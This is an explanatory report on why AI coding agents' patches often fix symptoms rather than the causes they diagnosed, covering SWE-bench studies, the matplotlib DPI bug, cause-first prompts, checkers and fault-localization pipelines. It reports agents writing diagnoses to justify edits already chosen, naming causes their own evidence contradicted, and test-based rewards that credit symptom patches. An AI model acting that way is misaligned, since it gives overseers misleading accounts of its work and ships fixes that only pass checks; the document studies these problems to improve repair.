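# Making AI coding agents fix the cause they diagnosed: prompts, pipelines, tests and rewards

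## How coding agents repair bugs, and how a fix comes apart from its diagnosis

A coding agent is a software system in which a large language model reads a program's files, runs commands, changes the code and reacts to the output. One of the main uses of coding agents is repairing bugs. The agent receives a written report of a failure and returns a patch, a set of changes to the source code. Along the way, it usually also produces a diagnosis, an account of where, why and under what conditions the program fails.

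A coding agent's patch does not always fix the cause it diagnosed. The root cause of a bug is the code or condition that first makes the program's state wrong. Correcting it removes the whole class of failures, while a symptom patch hides the reported failure and leaves the root cause in place. Suppose a function that reads dates returns nothing for 29 February, which crashes a page that prints the date. Making the page skip empty dates stops the crash, but every other part of the program that uses the function still receives nothing for that day. An agent can accurately describe the fault in the date function and then change only the page.

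Binding is any rule, hand-off, test or reward that makes a patch's acceptance depend on whether it addresses the diagnosed cause. Most experiments with binding count the patches that pass tests, and few check whether a patch addresses the cause the agent named. Other things, such as better searching or more attempts, can also raise the pass rate.

### The repair loop

An agent consists of a model and a framework, the program that gives the model its instructions and tools. SWE-agent and OpenHands are two such frameworks. In each round, the framework sends the model the task and the results so far. The model responds with an action, such as opening a file or running a test, and the framework executes it. The record of reasoning, actions and outputs on one task is called the trajectory.

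A typical repair begins with an issue, a bug report from a user. The agent searches the code for the files, functions or lines responsible, a step called fault localization. It writes a reproduction test, a short script that triggers the bug on the unrepaired code. Then it edits the source, reruns the script and perhaps the project's own tests, and submits the patch.

Frameworks recommend this order, but some give much more detail than others. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026), a study of 9,374 trajectories, reports that SWE-agent's instructions take about 350 characters, while OpenHands prescribes eight phases in 5,602. Models also depart from this order. In one pair of runs from the study, Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4 both used SWE-agent on a one-line bug in Django, a Python web framework, and took almost the same number of actions, 37 and 36. Claude browsed the code,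 reproduced the bug, made a single edit, verified it several times and solved the task. GPT-4 found the right file but edited it repeatedly, produced 28 syntax errors and never ran the project's tests.

No step in the basic loop compares the edit with the diagnosis. The diagnosis is free text that the model writes between searching and editing, and it may rest on a false claim about the code. After the edit, the agent usually checks its work with a reproduction script that it wrote from the issue. Such a script tends to test for the reported symptom, so a patch that fixes only the symptom passes.

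### How benchmarks judge a patch

Much of the research on these agents uses SWE-bench, a benchmark whose tasks come from real bugs in open-source Python projects. Each task pairs an issue with the reference patch, the change that the project's developers merged to fix it. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks from 12 projects. Human annotators screened these tasks and estimated how long each repair would take a person.

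The agent receives the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, but it does not see the tests used for scoring. After the agent submits a patch, the benchmark runs two groups of tests on the patched program. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code, and the patch must make them pass. Pass-to-pass tests already passed on the old code, and they check that the patch hasn't broken anything else. The benchmark counts a task as resolved if the patch passes all tests in both groups, regardless of how the agent explained the bug.

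Researchers in automatic program repair distinguish plausible patches, which pass the available tests, from correct ones, which make the program behave as intended on every input, including inputs that no test covers. Whether a patch is plausible depends on which tests are used. A patch can pass the agent's own script but fail the benchmark's hidden tests, and if those hidden tests are weak, an incorrect patch can still be counted as resolving the issue. Tests can also reject a reasonable repair because they require a detail that isn't in the issue.

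### A figure that doubles its resolution

One task from SWE-bench Verified, matplotlib-23476, shows how an agent can understand much of a bug and still repair the wrong thing. Matplotlib is a Python library for drawing charts, which it calls figures. Each figure has a resolution in dots per inch (DPI). A program can save a figure to a file and reload it later with pickle, Python's standard way of converting objects to bytes and back.

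On a high-density screen, such as an M1 Mac's, one unit of length on the page covers two physical pixels. The canvas, the layer between the figure and the display code, compensates by multiplying the figure's DPI by this pixel ratio, which Matplotlib documents as intended behaviour. A separate attribute keeps the original DPI. Before the fix, the routine that prepares a figure for saving stored the multiplied DPI. Loading the figure attached a new canvas, which treated the stored DPI as the original and multiplied it again when the figure was displayed.

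The arithmetic for a figure that starts at 100 DPI, on a screen with a pixel ratio of 2, runs as follows.

| Moment | DPI before the fix | DPI after the fix |
|---|---|---|
| The program creates the figure | 100 | 100 |
| The screen shows it | 200 | 200 |
| The save routine stores it | 200 | 100 |
| The program reloads it | 200 | 100 |
| The screen shows it again | 400 | 200 |
| The screen shows it after a second save and reload | 800 | 200 |

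The value of 200 on the screen is correct. The state first becomes wrong in the third row, when the save routine stores a screen-specific number as if it belonged to the figure. That is the root cause, and the 400 on the user's screen is the symptom. Matplotlib's *GitHub statistics for 3.5.3 (Aug 10, 2022)* (2022) lists both the user's issue, whose title names the symptom ("DPI of a figure is doubled after unpickling on M1 Mac"), and the developer's repair, whose title names the cause ("reset to original DPI in getstate").

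The reference patch adds three lines to the save routine, `__getstate__` in `figure.py`. In later copies of Matplotlib's code, one assignment there replaces the current DPI with the original before the figure is saved. The library's test for this runs without a Mac or a screen. It creates a figure at 42 DPI, sets the pixel ratio to 7, confirms that the DPI is now 294, saves and reloads the figure, and checks that the DPI is 42 again. A patch that corrected the DPI only when the figure next appeared on a screen would fail, because the reloaded figure would still have a DPI of 294.

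None of the 19 agents that Mehtiyev and Assunção compared solved this task, although the annotators had estimated that it would take a person under 15 minutes. The best agent took 61 steps. It found `figure.py` and recognized that the DPI was doubling, but it tried to stop the doubling by editing four other files, all display code. The fix had been public since August 2022, when *Matplotlib 3.5.3* (Sales de Andrade, 2022) announced a release that corrected the DPI of reloaded figures on high-density screens.

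This agent had correctly identified the file, `figure.py`, and the symptom, a DPI that doubles. But it treated the scaling as the error, when the error was saving the scaled number. Fault localization finds where a bug is, but diagnosing it also requires identifying which value is wrong there and when it becomes wrong.

### Right file, wrong level

The 19 agents in the study combine eight frameworks with 14 language models, and nearly every agent attempted all 500 tasks. Of those tasks, 29 were solved by every agent, 416 by some but not all, and 55 by none. From the 55 unsolved tasks, Mehtiyev and Assunção picked out 12 whose reference patch changes at most ten lines in a single file. The annotators estimated that each of the 12 would take a person no more than an hour.

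They compared these 12 unsolved tasks with 25 of similar size that every agent had solved. Patch size did not explain the difference in outcome. The unsolved tasks averaged 4.75 changed lines and the solved ones 3.76, a gap that chance could easily produce. Of 90 measured features, five differed at the usual threshold of significance, about as many as chance alone would yield. The largest difference is harder to attribute to chance, with the unsolved tasks averaging 2.42 fail-to-pass tests and the solved ones 1.24. Two thirds of the unsolved tasks came with code that reproduces the bug, compared with a quarter of the solved ones, so the agents evidently did not fail for lack of such code.

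Mehtiyev and Assunção then read the trajectories of the best-performing agents on the 12 tasks and compared the submitted patches with the reference patches. These agents found the right file in all 12 tasks and edited it in ten, but they failed every task. The researchers blamed ten of the failures on what they call architectural judgment, meaning that the agent intervened at the wrong level of the program or misjudged how much to change. They labeled nine of the ten roughly as follows (SymPy is a Python library for symbolic mathematics).

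| Task | What the agent's patch changed | What the reference patch changed |
|---|---|---|
| django-11477 | the calling function | the function it calls |
| django-13794 | the symptom | the root cause |
| django-14792 | the code that uses a value | the code that produces it |
| django-15252 | individual components | the code that coordinates them |
| django-10999 | what the issue proposed | the design |
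| matplotlib-23476 | the display code | the save routine |
| matplotlib-23299 | added a behaviour | removed a behaviour |
| sympy-20428 | operations | the type system |
| sympy-21930 | local and general code | local code only |

In the tenth case, django-16667, the agent got the control flow wrong. Of the two remaining failures, one happened because the agent abandoned a correct fix it had written, and the other because the agent did not know the right commands for TeX, a typesetting language.

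Mehtiyev and Assunção describe the pattern as patching symptoms instead of root causes. That description fits the matplotlib task and several of the Django tasks, but it fits others poorly. In sympy-21930, the agent changed too much. In django-10999, it followed the fix suggested in the issue, and the hidden tests may have required something the issue did not. The comparison also uses the developers' patch as the standard throughout, so a sound repair at a different level would look like an error of judgment.

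The sample is also small. The ten tasks are 2 percent of the benchmark and were chosen because every agent failed them. They can't be used to estimate how often agents patch symptoms on the 416 contested tasks, or how many symptom patches pass. Each agent ran once per task. The best agent, built on Claude Opus 4.5, resolved 79.2 percent of the benchmark, and newer models may since have solved some of the 12. The study does show that an agent can find the right file, write a patch that passes the agent's own tests, and still fail on a repair of a few lines.

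Agents that waited longer before their first edit resolved more tasks (a correlation of 0.68 across the 19 agents), and agents that spent more of their first ten steps patching resolved fewer (−0.78). Waiting may not be the cause, because stronger models may both wait longer and resolve more tasks. Swapping the model inside SWE-agent changed the resolution rate by up to 51.5 percentage points. Swapping the framework around Claude 4 Sonnet changed it by only 3.8 points, whereas the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 19.4 points from the same kind of change. Instructions are part of the framework, so these results are a reason to be cautious about how much a better prompt can help a strong model.

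### Working repairs with a wrong diagnosis

The matplotlib agent understood part of the problem but produced a patch that failed. A model can also produce a repair that works without understanding the problem, and the clearest measurements of this come from outside software. In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026) gave language models simulated gene networks to repair. Because the researchers had built the networks, they knew the fault in each one and could score the diagnosis separately from the repair, which SWE-bench does not do.

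Each network has 20 genes, three external signals and three visible traits. The researchers introduce one fault by locking a gene high or low, or by leaving a signal permanently on, which pushes at least one trait out of its healthy range. The agent cannot see how the genes connect. It has 31 experiments to block, weaken or boost genes and switch on signals, and it observes the traits each time. It must commit to a diagnosis before trying a repair, so it cannot find a repair that works and then invent an explanation.

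Claude Opus 4.6 restored all 20 networks of medium difficulty and scored 55 percent on diagnosis, with half credit for naming the right gene or signal but the wrong kind of fault. The diagnosis score comes from one run per network and has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 24 points either way. Across all 60 networks in the study, Opus repaired 98 percent and diagnosed 53 percent when no half credit was given. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also restored all 20 medium networks and scored 35 percent on diagnosis. All seven models scored higher on repair than on diagnosis, although GPT-4o, the weakest, scored so low on both that the difference means little.

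A repair can succeed without the right diagnosis because genes act on one another in chains. If a gene locked high overactivates a second gene, and the second gene disturbs a trait, then turning down the second gene restores the trait but leaves the first gene locked. This is like patching a symptom in software, and it counts as a repair because the repair score measures only the traits.

Gogleva and colleagues also found that lack of evidence explained little of the misdiagnosis, since the available experiments could identify the true fault in 53 of the 60 networks. Where experiments could rule out rival explanations, agents ran at least one such experiment in 91 percent of sessions, but they diagnosed the fault correctly in only 30 percent of the sessions where they ran one. One agent tested a suspected gene, G008, in three ways, and each result was evidence against it. The agent ran 14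 more experiments, named G008 anyway, and then repaired the network successfully.

To find the weak step, the researchers gave all seven models the same experimental logs. The models picked the right cause 88 to 100 percent of the time when a log came with the two rival causes and the result each would produce in every experiment. Accuracy fell to between 51 and 74 percent when the models had to work out those results themselves, so the difficulty lay in reasoning from a supposed cause to its consequences. Accuracy was also 71 percent in sessions where the agent tested the gene responsible in both directions, up and down, compared with 4 percent where it tested that gene in only one direction. Testing in both directions may not be what produces the success, since an agent that already suspects the right gene may test it more thoroughly.

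These percentages do not apply to software, because a coding agent can read the source, while the gene agents had to infer from the outside how the genes were connected. In both cases, though, a check of only the final outcome will accept any change that restores it. Matplotlib's test checked the reloaded figure before any screen could alter it, one step closer to the cause than the user's complaint, so it can catch a patch that only corrects the display.

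### Where a patch can be tied to its cause

Developers can impose binding at four points in an agent's work, and the DPI bug shows what each would involve.

A prompt can require the agent to name the cause before it edits the code. For matplotlib-23476, the agent would have to write down which number is wrong and when it first goes wrong. If it wrote that the save routine stores 200 where it should store 100, it would have little reason to open the display code. But if it named the scaling as the cause, the same requirement would commit it to the wrong repair.

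In a hand-off, one pipeline stage or agent passes its findings to another, which writes the patch. A pipeline that allowed edits only in `figure.py` would have ruled out all four files that the best agent changed. But this restriction alone would not have specified what to change in `figure.py`, and it would block edits to the right file whenever the first stage picked the wrong one.

After the edit, a verifier, which may be a test, another model or a second agent, accepts or rejects the patch. For the DPI bug, a useful test would save and reload a figure, then check its DPI before any display code runs. But someone has to think of that test, and an agent that has misdiagnosed the bug will probably write a test based on the same mistake.

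Developers can reward a model during training for repairing the causes of bugs, so that it does so without being instructed each time. They usually reward it for passing a test suite, so a patch that only treats the symptom gets the same reward as a repair of the cause if both pass. To distinguish the two, developers need either tests that symptom patches fail or a separate measure of whether the patch matches the diagnosis.

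## Prompts that require the agent to name the cause before it edits

The easiest way to tie an agent's fix to its diagnosis is to instruct the agent in its prompt to find and state the cause of a bug before changing any code. A developer can add this instruction in minutes, without training the model or installing extra software, but only the agent itself enforces it.

### The root-cause preamble

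*Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (Mohsin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed example of such an instruction. All its prompt and search experiments ran Qwen3-Coder-30B, an open-weight model with about 30 billion parameters, in mini-SWE-agent, a pared-down relative of SWE-agent. The agent attempted all 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. These experiments came before any of the training the paper describes.

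One experiment used eight preambles, each a block of text that describes a way of working and goes before the agent's standing instructions. One calls for writing tests before code, and another calls for a broad survey of the repository. The "root_cause" preamble forbids any edit until the agent can name the cause and explain how it leads to the symptom. Its six steps would apply to the DPI bug in Matplotlib as follows.

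| Step | What the preamble requires | On the DPI bug |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce | Write and run a minimal script that triggers the exact failure | Save and reload a figure at a pixel ratio of 2 and see its DPI reach 400 |
| Trace backward | Follow the failure upstream to the line where the state first becomes wrong | Go from the display code, through loading, to the save routine |
| Name the cause | Make a claim about concrete lines that a test could prove false | `__getstate__` stores 200 where it should store 100 |
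| Predict | Say which inputs should fail and which should pass, then run them | Figures saved at a ratio of 2 fail, and those saved at a ratio of 1 pass |
| Fix at the origin | Change the code at the cause, so that the whole class of failures disappears | Edit the save routine |
| Verify | Rerun the script, try related inputs and run the project's tests | Try other ratios, and a second save and reload |

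According to the preamble, a vague statement such as "something about None handling" is a sign that the agent hasn't found the cause yet. The preamble also bans patching the symptom by catching and ignoring exceptions, clamping an output or replacing it with a default to mask a bad computation, or writing a special case for the example in the issue.

The ban and the prediction step might not have stopped the agent that edited Matplotlib's display code. The ban doesn't list recalculating a DPI before display among its patches. And if the agent blamed the scaling, it would predict failures at a ratio of 2 and none at a ratio of 1, but a faulty save routine would produce the same results. To tell the two explanations apart, the agent would have to predict the number stored in the saved file. Gogleva and colleagues found that models are weak at this kind of reasoning from a supposed cause to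 its consequences.

### What eight preambles achieved together

Mohsin and colleagues ran every issue once under each of the eight preambles. On 305 of the 500 issues (61.0 percent), at least one of the eight attempts passed the hidden tests. This count uses the hidden tests to identify a successful attempt. An agent in real use would have to pick one of its eight patches without them, and would sometimes pick a wrong one.

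The appendices print all eight preambles but give no separate rate for any of them. Mohsin and colleagues state only that the union is higher than any single preamble's result, so their experiment doesn't show whether the root-cause preamble helped, hurt or made no difference.

The nearest comparison is eight attempts by the same model without the preambles. Those solved 49.1 percent of one group of 230 issues at least once and 46.7 percent of the other 270, or about 239 of the 500. The eight preambles solved 66 more. Mohsin and colleagues did not set up the two runs as a matched pair, and the ordinary attempts relied on random sampling for variety. The gap suggests that different instructions lead an agent to different repairs, but it does not show which instruction helped most.

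Separate rates would not have answered the question either, because the control preamble is also a cause-first prompt. Mohsin and colleagues meant it as a neutral baseline, but it tells the agent to state a root-cause hypothesis about a line or function, confirm it by reading the code, and avoid patching over the symptom. Comparing it with the root-cause preamble would show the effect of making the rule stricter.

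### Hypotheses tested with a debugger

The root-cause preamble follows an older method that Zeller, a software engineering researcher, named scientific debugging. He advised developers to keep a log of their hypotheses, predictions, experiments, observations and conclusions. Kang, Yoo and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable Automated Debugging via Large Language Model-driven Scientific Debugging*, had a language model write this log before it wrote a fix.

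The AutoSD system gives ChatGPT the faulty function, a failing test and the error message. The model writes a hypothesis and an experiment to test it. The experiment can be a debugger command that stops the program at some line and prints a value, or a trial edit followed by the failing test. AutoSD runs the experiment and returns the output, and the model then labels the hypothesis as supported, rejected or undecided. After at most three rounds, AutoSD deletes the rejected hypotheses from the prompt and prompts the model for the repaired code.

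Kang and colleagues compared this with asking the same model directly for a fix. They inspected the patches by hand and counted a patch as correct only if it was equivalent to the developers' fix, which is a stricter standard than passing tests.

| Benchmark | Correct fixes, asked directly | Correct fixes, AutoSD |
|---|---|---|
| 200 short Python functions with an inserted fault | 177 | 187 |
| Defects4J 1.2 (real Java bugs) | 87 | 76 |
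| Defects4J 2.0 (further real Java bugs) | 110 | 113 |
| Total | 374 | 376 |

Writing and testing hypotheses made almost no difference to the total. The model was an early one, and AutoSD gave it the faulty function, so it never had to trace a failure across files, which is where the Matplotlib agent went wrong. The result therefore provides little evidence about the root-cause preamble's second step, but it counts against the idea that stating a hypothesis improves repairs by itself.

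Running the experiments for real improved the results. When Kang and colleagues let the model invent the debugger output on the Python functions, the share of runs that produced a plausible patch fell from 73 to 63 percent. The model could also signal that it had gathered enough information to write the fix. Runs with that signal were 12.4 percentage points more likely to produce a plausible patch when the output was real. They were 11 points less likely to when it was invented, so the model's confidence was misleading when it had checked its diagnosis only against its own guesses.

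However, some of AutoSD's experiments cannot distinguish a cause from a symptom. A hypothesis may describe what is wrong or only how to fix it, and a trial edit that makes the failing test pass can count as support, even though a patch to the symptom would also make it pass. Printing the value at a suspect line is more informative because it can show that the state was already wrong before the program reached that line.

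Kang and colleagues also asked 20 students and professional developers to judge patches with and without AutoSD's log. The log improved their accuracy on five of six real bugs. It lowered accuracy on one of the artificial bugs, where the participants who answered incorrectly had accepted the explanation without much scrutiny.

A more recent experiment found a larger effect from requiring the agent to reason. *Enforcing Code Reasoning in Agentic Scaffold for More Effective Issue Resolution* (2026) describes DeskCheck, an agent that must trace execution paths and specific inputs through the code in writing at several stages of a repair. Using the model MiniMax-M3, the researchers removed this reasoning from every stage, then restored it one stage at a time.

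| Stages with compulsory reasoning | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| None | 53% |
| Fault localization | 56% |
| Fault localization and repair | 58% |
| Fault localization, repair and audit of the patch | 61% |
| All of these and the writing of tests | 68% |

Mini-SWE-agent also resolved 53 percent with the same model, so splitting the work into stages did not help without the reasoning. The largest gain, seven points, came from making the agent work out inputs and expected outputs before it wrote tests. Reasoning before and during the edit together added five points. These figures measure how many patches pass tests, and the experiment does not show whether DeskCheck's patches fixed the causes it had worked out.

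### Asking whether a patch is fundamental or symptomatic

SIADAFIX (Cao and Yu, 2025), a system built at the carmaker Li Auto, requires its repair agent to write one report before the fix and another after it. The first, an "Issue Analysis Report", gives the root cause, the boundary cases to cover and the steps to reproduce the bug. The second lists only tests and their results, so the agent never has to explain how its edit relates to the cause it reported.

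A second prompt tells a checker to work out the root cause from the issue and separate it from the symptoms. The checker then classifies the patch as fundamental if it addresses the root cause directly, symptomatic if it only masks or bypasses the error, or compensatory if it avoids the problem by some other mechanism. If the checker decides that the patch hasn't solved the issue, the repairing agent gets its comments and tries again.

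For the DPI bug, storing the original DPI would be a fundamental fix, and correcting the number in the display code would be a symptomatic one. A patch to the loading routine that replaced the stored DPI with the original would probably be compensatory. The file would still contain the wrong number, but Matplotlib's test might well pass because it reads the DPI only after loading. Whether a project should accept such a patch depends on what else reads the file, and the checker's one-line definitions don't cover that.

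The checker must output a written summary and a true-or-false verdict on whether the patch fixed the issue, but the output has no field for the class. The prompt tells the checker to consider whether the patch solves the fundamental problem or merely makes errors disappear, but doesn't require it to fail a symptomatic patch. The basic checker also sees only the issue and the patch, so it compares the patch with the cause it infers itself and cannot tell whether the agent ignored its own report. An enhanced version also reads the agent's trajectory.

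Cao and Yu tested SIADAFIX with Claude 4 Sonnet on SWE-bench Lite, which has 300 issues. The repairing agent alone resolved 142 (47.3 percent), and adding the checker raised this to 159 (53.0 percent). The full system, which adds two components that rewrite the issue and adjust the amount of work to its difficulty, resolved 182 (60.7 percent). The 17 extra issues resolved with the checker may be due as much to the second attempts it triggers as to its judgment of causes. Cao and Yu do not test the three classes separately or report how often the checker used each one.

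They also never test the repairing agent without requiring a root-cause report, so the effect of that requirement is unknown. With the requirement in its prompt, the agent resolved 142 issues on its own, while SWE-agent resolved 170 with the same model. The agents' different tools could explain the gap, but requiring the report did not close it.

### When the agent audits its own patch

Mohsin and colleagues had the agent audit its own patch, without a separate checker. After it submitted the patch, they gave it a new prompt to act as a hostile reviewer and "assume it is wrong until you prove otherwise". The agent had to derive the correct result from the issue before looking at the patch again. It then had to check whether each edit removed the cause or masked a symptom further along, and reject swallowed exceptions, clamped values and special cases for the reported input. It could make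 up to three such passes.

The audited agent resolved 184 of 500 issues (36.8 percent), and a single attempt without an audit resolved 189. That difference is too small to mean much, but the audits took more than four times as many steps. Between 78 and 85 percent of the passes changed no code.

Most of these passes can't have been cases where the agent rightly left a correct patch alone. The agent used nearly all the passes allowed, and about 63 percent of its final patches failed the benchmark's tests, so at least roughly two passes in five must have left a failing patch unchanged. The agent edited an average of only 1.10 distinct locations per issue across its first attempt and three audits, so when it started in the wrong place, it nearly always stayed there.

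Explicitly telling the agent to look for symptom patches was not enough here, probably because the agent judged its patch with the same understanding of the bug that it had used to write it. Cao and Yu gave this reason for hiding the repairing agent's work from their basic checker. Their result was better, but it does not prove this explanation because they also used a stronger model and a different benchmark.

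### Whether agents follow the steps

A prompt can influence a repair only as far as the agent follows it, and usually nothing stops the agent from skipping a step. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) describe plans given in prompts as advisory in *From Plan to Action*. They studied 21,120 SWE-agent trajectories from four models: GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small. Most of the work used 497 issues from SWE-bench Verified.

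SWE-agent's standard plan divides the usual repair loop into four phases: search, reproduction, patch and validation. Liu and colleagues compared this plan with seven alternatives:

- no plan at all
- the plan without reproduction
- the plan without validation
- the plan with the project's existing tests run at the start and end
- the plan with a written summary of the changes at the end
- the plan with reproduction moved after the patch
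- the standard plan, repeated to the agent every five steps

They scored how closely each trajectory followed its plan by multiplying three fractions and taking the cube root. The first fraction is the share of planned phases that the agent carried out, and the second is the share that it carried out in the planned order. The third falls below 1 when the agent adds phases that aren't in the plan. An agent that only searched and patched would complete two of the four phases, in order and with nothing added, so it would score (0.5 × 0.5 × 1)^(1/3), or about 0.63.

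Every model except Devstral-small tended to skip reproducing the issue, the first step of the root-cause preamble. Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1 had significantly higher scores for following the plan on the issues they resolved than on those they didn't. The other two models showed no clear relation between score and resolution. GPT-5 mini skipped reproduction on easy issues and followed the plan more closely on hard ones, so a low score could just mean that the issue was easy.

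All four models resolved fewer issues without a plan, and overall a plan with a missing phase hurt more than having none. Repeating the standard plan every five steps raised every model's success rate. Repeating a cause-first rule might also help, since an agent may work through dozens of files and error messages between reading the rule and making an edit.

Longer plans did not reliably help. When the plan added runs of the project's existing tests, DeepSeek-V3 resolved fewer issues, and Liu and colleagues suspect that the long test output drew it into fixing the test environment. DeepSeek-R1 did badly even when the plan added only a final summary, and it made repeated errors in its tool calls on 413 issues. Moving issue reproduction to after the patch brought no real gain for DeepSeek-V3. It resolved 196 issues instead of 191, but its success rate on the issues that came out the same way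 in repeated runs of the standard plan went from 38.3 to 38 percent.

None of the eight plans included a diagnosis step, so these results apply to cause-first prompts only by analogy. Liu and colleagues conclude that an extra phase helps when it matches the way a model already works and can distract it otherwise. The same may be true of a phase in which the agent names the cause.

They also found that some issues were solved only when the agent had no plan. In these cases, the plan had led the agent to write an incorrect reproduction test, and it then kept changing its patch to satisfy that test. Without the plan, it skipped the test and wrote a correct patch, perhaps because it had seen the fix in training. The root-cause preamble makes each later step depend on the reproduction script, so a script that triggers the wrong failure could mislead the agent in the same way.

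The wording of a prompt can change an agent's behavior a great deal. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) gave agents issues that no longer needed a fix and measured how often they correctly left the code alone. Given only the issue, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 65.0 percent of the time and GPT-5.4 mini 60.5 percent. Explicitly telling the agents to edit the code lowered these rates to 56.5 and 36.5 percent, while telling them to first check whether the problem still existed, and to change nothing if it didn't, raised the rates to 80.5 and 88.5 percent.

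Telling the agents to reproduce the problem was not enough unless the prompt also allowed them to leave the code unchanged. A cause-first prompt could similarly allow the agent to report that it has not found the cause. The root-cause preamble tells it only to keep looking, so an agent running out of steps may settle for a cause that sounds specific.

### An explanation that justifies the edit

Even an agent that follows every step may write its explanation to fit an edit it has already chosen, because a prompt controls the order of the text but not when the model settles on a change. Issues often suggest a fix or mention the file where the error appeared, which may lead the model to favor a particular edit from the start. When the prompt then asks for a cause, the easiest answer is one that makes that edit look reasonable. For the DPI bug, the agent could write that the display code multiplies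 the number once too often, which is specific and sounds like a root cause.

A diagnosis that matches the edit may not have guided it, because the two would also match if the agent wrote the diagnosis to defend the edit. A mismatch is still a useful warning sign. *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (2025) compared the thoughts and actions of three agents and found that mismatches were rare but closely associated with failed runs. In one of those runs, an agent that had already found a plausible fix tried to refine it and then submitted an empty one.

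For a more direct test, researchers could stop an agent after it names a cause, replace that statement with one that places the cause elsewhere in the code, and let the agent continue. If the edit moved to the new location, the stated cause would be guiding the repair. Otherwise, the explanation would have little effect on what the agent edits.

Some evidence suggests that a correct diagnosis usually leads to a correct fix. *SWEeper-Bench* (2026) had 14 agents look for bugs in interactive software, and a language model judged how far each trajectory got. The agents reached the feature containing the bug in 75.4 percent of trajectories, identified the faulty behavior in 50.0 percent, and produced a patch that passed the target test in 41.0 percent. So at most nine percentage points were lost between identifying the faulty behavior and fixing it, including trajectories where the agent never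 found the root cause. On tasks like these, a prompt that helps agents find the bug could improve results more than one that makes them fix a cause they have already diagnosed correctly.

### A format that a program could check

An agent writing free text can easily make a cause and an edit appear to agree. A stricter prompt would require separate entries that a program can compare with the patch and the running code. Four entries would cover the main links: the cause, the evidence for it, the line to edit and the change the edit should produce. For the DPI bug, they might read as follows.

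| Entry | What the agent would write | What a program could check |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | `__getstate__` stores the DPI after the screen has doubled it | The failing run executes this function |
| Evidence | A script that saves a 100 DPI figure at a pixel ratio of 2 and prints the stored value, 200 | The script prints 200 on the unrepaired code |
| Edited line | The assignment in `__getstate__` that sets the stored DPI | The patch changes this line and makes no unexplained edits elsewhere |
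| Predicted change | The stored value becomes 100, and figures saved at a ratio of 1 stay the same | The scripts print these values on the patched code |

The agent would have to commit to all four entries before editing. Otherwise it could write the prediction after seeing the result of its change. If a check failed, the framework could reject the patch or send the agent back to its diagnosis, so the rule would no longer depend on the agent's compliance.

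An agent with the wrong diagnosis could still pass all four checks. It could name the display code as the cause, show that the DPI rises from 200 to 400 there, edit that code and correctly predict that the DPI will stay at 200. To expose the mistake, the form would also need a question about whether the value entering the named code is already wrong. The display code receives 200 from the reloaded figure, when it should receive 100. To recognize this error, the agent has to know the correct value, and no format can provide that value.

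The form would also help the agent keep track of its diagnosis. *Towards Structured, State-Aware, and Execution-Grounded Reasoning for Software Engineering Agents* (2026), a position paper, argues that current agents keep no explicit record of their hypotheses, so they have to reconstruct their understanding from the whole prompt history and may forget an assumption or contradict it later. A framework could show the agent the completed form at intervals, as Liu and colleagues did with the plan.

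*Independent Patch Verification for Coding Agents with a Bidirectional Reconstruct-and-Verify Framework* (2026) describes RETRACE, a system that can check explanations written in ordinary prose. It reads a finished patch, reconstructs the reasoning that would lead to it and compares this with the agent's own. If the agent's reasoning supports the repair but the code carries it out badly, RETRACE sends the agent back to the patch. In other cases it can send the agent back to its reasoning, or to both. This could catch an agent that described the save routine and then edited the display code, but it would be less likely to catch one that was wrong about the cause and edited accordingly.

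Nobody appears to have published a controlled test of a prompt that requires the agent to cite the cause when it writes the fix. Such a test would run the same model on the same issues for the same number of steps, with and without the requirement. In a third set of runs, the agent would write something equally long on another subject, because extra reasoning might help regardless of its subject. The researchers would have to run the hidden tests and also check whether each patch changed the code the agent had named and had the effect the agent had predicted.

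## Pipelines that locate the fault first and confine the patch to it

An agent can ignore a prompt that tells it to find the cause before it edits. A pipeline removes that choice because ordinary program code runs the stages in a fixed order, and the model only does the work within each stage. *A Survey of LLM-based Software Repair* (Yang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference to separate workflows that a designer specifies from agents in which the model decides what to do next. In a pipeline that locates the fault first, the stage that writes the patch can't start until an earlier stage has chosen a place in the code.

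The location of a fault is only part of its diagnosis. A pipeline that confines the patch to that location can stop an agent from blaming one function and editing another, but it can't ensure that the agent edits the right function correctly.

### Scoring code by the tests that run it

Fault localization is older than language models. Spectrum-based methods run a test suite, record which parts of the program each test executes, and give high scores to the parts that run mostly in failing tests. One widely used formula, Ochiai, scores each part as follows:

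score = f / √(F × (f + p))

Here f is the number of failing tests that run the part, p is the number of passing tests that run it, and F is the number of failing tests in the whole suite. The score is 1 if every failing test runs the part and no passing test does, and 0 if no failing test runs it.

Take the program whose date reader returns nothing for 29 February, which crashes the page that prints the date. Suppose the program has four tests and only the last one fails.

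| Function | Read 3 March (passes) | Export 3 March (passes) | Print 3 March (passes) | Print 29 February (fails) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date reader (root cause) | runs | runs | runs | runs | 1/√(1 × 4) = 0.50 |
| Page printer (crash site) | – | – | runs | runs | 1/√(1 × 2) = 0.71 |
| Exporter | – | runs | – | – | 0 |

The page printer scores highest, although it is only where the program crashes. The date reader contains the root cause, but every passing test also runs it, which lowers its score. The stack trace that Python prints after a crash would not help either, because it lists only unfinished function calls, and the date reader has already returned by then.

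A more varied test suite can correct the ranking. If a fifth test exports 29 February and also fails, the date reader scores 2/√(2 × 5), or 0.63, while the page printer and the exporter both score 0.50. The date reader now ranks first because both failing tests run it, even though they fail in different ways.

These scores require a failing test, and a user's issue often comes without one. *From Finding to Fixing* (Shi, Yang and Chen, 2026) therefore divides recent methods by what they start from. In issue-based methods, a language model searches the project using the text of the issue. Test-based methods start from a failing test and the code it runs. Some of these, such as FlexFL, still use spectrum-based scores to collect candidates, which a model then inspects and reranks.

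### Two pipelines from 2024

Xia and colleagues built Agentless in 2024 as an alternative to agents that choose their own actions. It narrows the search for the fault in three stages, then writes many patches and picks one.

| Stage | What Agentless works from | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Files | The issue and the project's tree of file names | A short list of suspicious files |
| Functions | Outlines of those files, without the function bodies | Suspicious classes and functions |
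| Lines | The full code of those classes and functions | The places to edit |
| Edits | The code around those places | A set of different patches, sampled from the model |
| Selection | The results of running tests on each patch | One patch |

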